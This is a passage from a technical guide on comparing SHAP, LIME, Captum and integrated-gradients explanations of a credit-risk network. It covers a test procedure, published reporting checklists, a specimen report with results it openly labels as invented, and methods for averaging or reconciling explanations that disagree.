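2. Freeze the model, the data preparation and the test rows. Save the network's weights, switch it to evaluation mode and draw the test applicants at random from held-out data. Applicants near the approval threshold may need a sample of their own, since a random draw can contain very few of them.
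3. Fix the explained output and the feature groups. SHAP and LIME can call one wrapper function that takes the bank's original columns and returns the log-odds of default. Integrated gradients works on the network's own inputs, so its attributions for each variable's one-hot columns have to be added up. Before going on, check that every library gets the same log-odds for the same applicant.
4. Align the baselines or background data. Save the background rows to a file and use that file for every method that accepts them. Captum's integrated gradients and KernelSHAP need one run per background row, followed by averaging. LIME has no equivalent setting, so the report should say how it drew its artificial rows.
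5. Raise the sample counts until the results settle. Double the number of coalitions, artificial rows or integration steps, and stop when the top three features change for fewer than, say, 2% of applicants. Features with nearly equal attributions may never settle, and the analyst should report those as ties.
6. Repeat each method with different seeds, first with the same background and then with a new background each time.
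7. Measure agreement, faithfulness and stability for each applicant, and only then average over applicants.

Setting a seed doesn't always make a run repeatable, as Hwang and colleagues found with KernelSHAP's coalition sampling, so analysts should save the attributions from every run.

Five runs per applicant are enough to describe typical variation across a large test set, but too few to say much about any one applicant. If debt ranks in the top three in all five runs, its long-run rate of doing so could still be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is at least 95% would take 59 runs without an exception. Five runs also give ten pairs to compare, but the pairs are not independent because they share runs. An analyst who wants a margin of error for the average agreement should therefore resample applicants, not pairs.

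### Default and aligned settings

The analyst should run the comparison twice, once with each library's defaults and once with aligned settings. The default run shows the explanations most users will see, and the aligned run tests whether the libraries produce matching explanations when they are set up to compute the same thing.

| Default settings | Aligned settings | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
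| Disagree | Agree | The defaults caused the disagreement |
| Disagree | Disagree | Different definitions, different code or remaining sampling error |
| Agree | Agree | The differences in settings matter little for this model |
| Agree | Disagree | A mistake in the alignment, or differences that happened to cancel out |

To find out which default matters, the analyst can start from the aligned settings and restore one default at a time. The separate effects need not add up to the combined effect. With only 25 coalitions, for example, Captum's KernelSHAP may vary so much between runs that changing the baseline makes no visible difference.

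### Checking a disagreement

Sarpong and Commey propose a four-step check before anyone reports that two methods disagree:

1. Verify that both methods explain the same output and use the same features.
2. Compare their value functions and baselines.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with a larger budget.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three steps reveal no mismatch.

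With 23 random coalitions, Captum wrongly ranked credit history above debt. The third step would have caught this, because a larger run would have put debt back on top. SHAP and LIME will normally fail the second step, because LIME has no value function to match. The correct finding to report is then that the two methods measured different things.

When methods make different choices, their disagreement can reflect the model too. Sarpong and Commey also state as a principle that it reflects only the choices, which is too strong. For example, from a baseline of zero, Shapley values and integrated gradients agree on $x_1x_2$ but not on $x_1^2x_2$. If the two methods differ by more than their approximation errors, the model is curved in a way that the corner points alone don't show.

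### Reporting checklists

The same survey, from July 2026, has a ten-item checklist for any study that uses attributions. One of its two worked examples is a credit-risk model:

| Item | What to report | Credit-risk example |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Model, training data and explained output | Boosted trees; probability of default |
| R2 | Features, grouping and any changes for display | 14 columns |
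| R3 | Baseline or reference distribution | 1,000 training rows |
| R4 | Value function or perturbation distribution | Interventional |
| R5 | Path or coalition strategy, with the number of steps or samples | Exact TreeSHAP calculation |
| R6 | Mathematical properties that hold and fail | Completeness, symmetry and others hold |
| R7 | Approximation error, seeds and variation | No sampling error |
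| R8 | At least one randomisation check | Passed |
| R9 | At least one faithfulness metric and one stability metric | Infidelity of 0.012 with random noise |
| R10 | Known failures likely in this setting | Income and debt ratio correlate at 0.71 |

The example shows how short such a report can be, but it leaves gaps. It gives no stability metric, although R9 requires one. "No sampling error" is true only for those 1,000 rows, since another 1,000 would give somewhat different attributions. The randomisation check compares the attributions with those "under random weights", but the example doesn't explain what "random weights" means for a model made of trees.

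Sarpong and Commey present their ten-item checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard. It doesn't include the library version, which can determine how many features SHAP reports, the agreement between methods, or the level of agreement expected by chance. A comparison of libraries needs to add all three.

Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, set out 14 items for tools that support clinical decisions. They argue that existing medical AI checklists, such as TRIPOD+AI and CLAIM, don't deal adequately with explanations. Under CLIX-M, developers measure how far explanations agree on features across a group of patients and on signs for each patient, and clinicians rate explanations for relevance, coherence and usefulness for action.

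A coherence rating can't replace a test of faithfulness, because an accurate explanation of a bad model may get a low rating. CLIX-M suggests measuring confidence by resampling the data and retraining the model, but these methods don't isolate how much the explainer itself varies on one fixed model. The CLIX-M paper calls the checklist provisional and describes plans to refine it with a panel of experts.

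R9 leaves another gap because it calls for a metric but not for the metric's assumptions. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) provides a one-page form for documenting a metric's assumptions, known failures, conflicts with other metrics, and ways for an explanation to score well without being good. Its filled-in example is for the area under a deletion curve. An explanation could score well on this metric by highlighting features whose removal makes the input look unnatural.

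The form has no field for whether a high or low score is good, but it needs one. The example describes a good result as a "high" score, even though a faithful explanation normally gives a small area under the deletion curve.

| | Sarpong and Commey | CLIX-M | Evaluation card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | An attribution | Explanations in a clinical tool | A metric |
| Baseline and explained output | Required | Not named | Only where the metric depends on them |
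| Agreement between explanations | Not required | Features and signs | Not covered |
| Variation | Seeds and variance, where feasible | Resampled data and retrained models | Stability of the metric |
| Judgement of users | Not required | Clinicians' ratings | Only for metrics based on users |

Sarpong and Commey's list is the best starting point for a comparison on one fixed model because it covers the choices that most often cause disagreement.

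Stability results should also name the explanation method. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, measured how much heat maps for 2,430 chest X-rays changed as three networks were trained further. InceptionV3 appeared most stable when the heat maps were made with LayerCAM, with an overlap of 0.777 against 0.699 for DenseNet201, but with Grad-CAM++ DenseNet201 was ahead, at 0.690 against 0.643 for InceptionV3. A developer could therefore report only the more flattering result without readers knowing.

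### Reporting a distribution over runs

Hwang and colleagues argue that a single SHAP run is one draw from a distribution and that analysts should report the distribution. Their model report covers the German Credit applicant whose explanation was so unstable despite a 94% predicted risk. These are three of its rows:

| Feature | Median attribution | Range over five runs | Range of ranks | Runs in top three |
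|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings status | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1–4 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1–6 | 3 of 5 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2–11 | 1 of 5 |

An analyst who ran SHAP only once could have named existing credits as the second most important factor, although that feature's median attribution is almost zero. The report also lists a "stable core" of features that reach the top three in at least four of five runs. No feature meets that criterion for this applicant. Hwang and colleagues describe the four-of-five rule as an illustration, not a validated threshold.

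Means have an advantage over medians because they still satisfy completeness. If every run uses all coalitions and its own 100 background rows, the mean of five runs also equals the result of one run with all 500 rows. The analyst can therefore report the mean as the explanation and the spread as its uncertainty.

### A specimen report

This example compares explanations of the bank's network. It leaves out InterpretML because that library's SHAP and LIME classes would run the same SHAP and LIME packages again, and its EBM would be a second model.

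| Item | Entry (all numbers invented except library versions) |
|---|---|
| Question | Which features account for the gap in log-odds between an applicant and the bank's other applicants? |
| Model | PyTorch network with 12 features, dropout off, one saved set of weights |
| Libraries | SHAP 0.54.1, Captum 0.9.0, lime 0.2.0.1; Python and PyTorch versions in the saved environment file |
| Test rows | 200 held-out applicants, drawn at random before any explainer ran |
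| Explained output | Log-odds of default |
| Background | 100 training rows, in one file for SHAP and Captum |
| Default run | SHAP: 2,072 coalitions, at most ten features. Captum KernelSHAP: 25 coalitions, zero baseline |
| Aligned run | SHAP: all 4,094 coalitions, no feature selection. Captum KernelSHAP: 2,000 coalitions per background row. Integrated gradients: 200 steps per row. lime: 5,000 artificial rows, regression mode, default bins |
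| Repeats | Five runs with the same background, five with new backgrounds |
| Faithfulness | Mean squared error in predicting the fall in log-odds when random pairs of features are replaced from the background: SHAP 0.04, integrated gradients 0.05, shuffled SHAP values 0.31. LIME not scored, because its coefficients compare quartiles |

The results give the percentage of applicants for whom two explanations shared three, two, one or none of their top three features. For repeated runs, they give the percentage of run pairs with each number of shared features.

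| Comparison (all results invented except the chance level) | 3 shared | 2 shared | 1 shared | 0 shared | Mean agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP in SHAP and Captum, defaults | 10% | 35% | 43% | 12% | 0.48 |
| KernelSHAP in SHAP and Captum, aligned | 94% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0.98 |
| SHAP and integrated gradients, aligned | 60% | 33% | 7% | 0% | 0.84 |
| SHAP and LIME, aligned where possible | 22% | 48% | 26% | 4% | 0.63 |
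| Two Captum KernelSHAP runs, same background | 91% | 9% | 0% | 0% | 0.97 |
| Two SHAP runs, new backgrounds | 78% | 21% | 1% | 0% | 0.92 |
| Chance level for random lists (calculated) | under 1% | 12% | 49% | 38% | 0.25 |

The plain-language finding, also invented, could read:

With default settings, SHAP and Captum usually shared one or two of an applicant's top three features. With matched settings, they shared all three for almost every applicant and differed no more than two Captum runs differed from each other, so the default settings caused most of the disagreement. Integrated gradients and LIME measure different things, and their lists matched SHAP's less often. New background rows changed SHAP's top three in about one comparison in five, so the bank should check those applicants with more rows before giving them reasons.

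### If the explanations still differ

The simplest option is to report every explanation. *XALIGN* treats disagreement as a sign of where to look more closely, since it may point to feature interactions, a sharply curved decision boundary or a region with little data. Reporting them all suits a developer who can investigate further, but it is less useful for a rejected applicant, who needs reasons rather than three competing lists. Each list also needs a note on which question it answers, or readers may pick the method they know best, as some data scientists do.

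Choosing by purpose works better when someone has to act on the explanation:

| Question | Suitable explanation |
|---|---|
| How would the score respond to a very small change? | Gradient |
| What if one feature took a particular new value? | Rerun the model with that value |
| What accounts for the gap between this applicant and a chosen group? | Shapley values with that group as background |
| Does the model itself depend on this column? | Direct changes to the column, with the others fixed |
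| Which features explain an EBM's score? | The EBM's own contributions |

The analyst should choose which explanation to use in the first step of the procedure, because an analyst who has already seen the results can pick the most convenient one.

#### Averaging explanations

Averaging can reduce error, and Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, prove by how much. Their combined explanation is $\phi^\omega=\sum_i\omega_i\phi^i$, where the weights $\omega_i$ are not negative and add up to 1. For infidelity, written *Q*, the result is

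$$Q(\phi^\omega)=\sum_i\omega_i Q(\phi^i)-\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\sum_i\omega_i\big(I^\top(\phi^i-\phi^\omega)\big)^2\Big]$$

The last term measures how much the explanations' predictions differ from the combined prediction. It can't be negative, so the combination always scores at least as well as the weighted average of its members' scores, though it may not beat the best member.

The product model $x_1x_2$ at (2, 3) shows both effects. Removing either feature, or both, lowers the output by 6.

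| Explanation | Predicted fall, one removed | Predicted fall, both removed | Mean squared error, single removals | Mean squared error, all three removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Shapley values | 3 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Equal average | 4.5 | 9 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| Best weights for all three removals | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

Over all three removals, the equal average does better than either the gradient or the Shapley values alone, and weighting the gradient by one third and the Shapley values by two thirds does better still. For single removals, the gradient alone matches the change in output exactly, and averaging makes it worse. The combined numbers also lose their meaning, because the weighted average of 4 is neither the drop in output from removing one feature, which is 6, nor each feature's share of the total, which is 3.

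Decker and colleagues choose the weights to optimise one metric, so the combined explanation has that metric's weaknesses. On the image network VGG16, their seven gradient-based methods had average sensitivities from 0.515 to 0.994, where lower is more stable. A plain average of the methods scored 0.596, and the combination optimised for stability scored 0.424. The most stable single method was guided backpropagation, whose explanations hardly change when a network's parameters are randomised. Optimising for stability alone could therefore favour an explanation that reveals little about the model.

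*AGREE* (Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2023) combines explanations by averaging the features' ranks, and can give more weight to methods that agree with the others. Similar methods can then outweigh a different one. If three Shapley explanations have the same top three features and LIME shares only one of them, weighting by average overlap gives LIME 12.5% of the total weight, even though the three Shapley explanations may be little more than one calculation repeated.

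Putting attributions on a common scale can reverse their meaning. If three features raise the predicted risk by 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, subtracting the mean turns these into 0.10, 0 and −0.10, so the third feature appears to lower the risk. In *NormEnsembleXAI*, Hryniewska-Guzik, Sawicki and Biecek (2024) warn about such sign changes. They combined 12 kinds of Captum explanation for an image network, and the best way to combine them depended on the metric.

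*WISCA* (2025), a method for tabular data, reduces the weight of attributions for uncertain predictions, down to zero at maximum uncertainty. For a bank, this would give the least weight to borderline applicants, whose explanations may matter most.

Averaging explanations is safest across repeated runs of one method with the same settings, because every run estimates the same quantity. A report that averages across different methods should also include each method's explanation and the weights used in the average.

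Instead of averaging, *GRANITE* splits the data into regions where interactions or dependence between features have less influence, so that methods can agree within each region. Suppose a model predicts default only when debt is high and credit history is short. Among applicants with short histories, the prediction depends on debt alone, which removes one reason for the methods' attributions to differ. But if the background data also comes from that region, credit history gets an attribution of zero, even though a longer history would change the prediction. The report therefore has to state the region along with the explanation.

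#### Changing the model

A bank can avoid choosing between explainers by replacing the network with a glass-box model such as an EBM. The EBM's contributions describe the model that makes the decisions, but the bank still has to choose a reference point and decide how to present pair terms.

If explanations of the network disagree, training an EBM alongside it doesn't show which one is right. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that attributions can differ even between models that make the same predictions.

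Another approach is to train a network so that explanation methods agree about it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* adds a penalty during training when plain gradients and integrated gradients differ. On California housing data, the share of feature pairs that these two methods ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. For SmoothGrad and LIME, which the penalty did not include, it rose from 56% to 79%. On an electricity price dataset, increasing agreement lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

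The penalty changes the model, possibly by making it closer to linear, so the new explanations can't show which explanation of the original network was right. The paper also says that agreement alone doesn't make a model more interpretable. A bank that has not yet deployed a model might accept the loss of accuracy, but it would have to validate the new network from the beginning.
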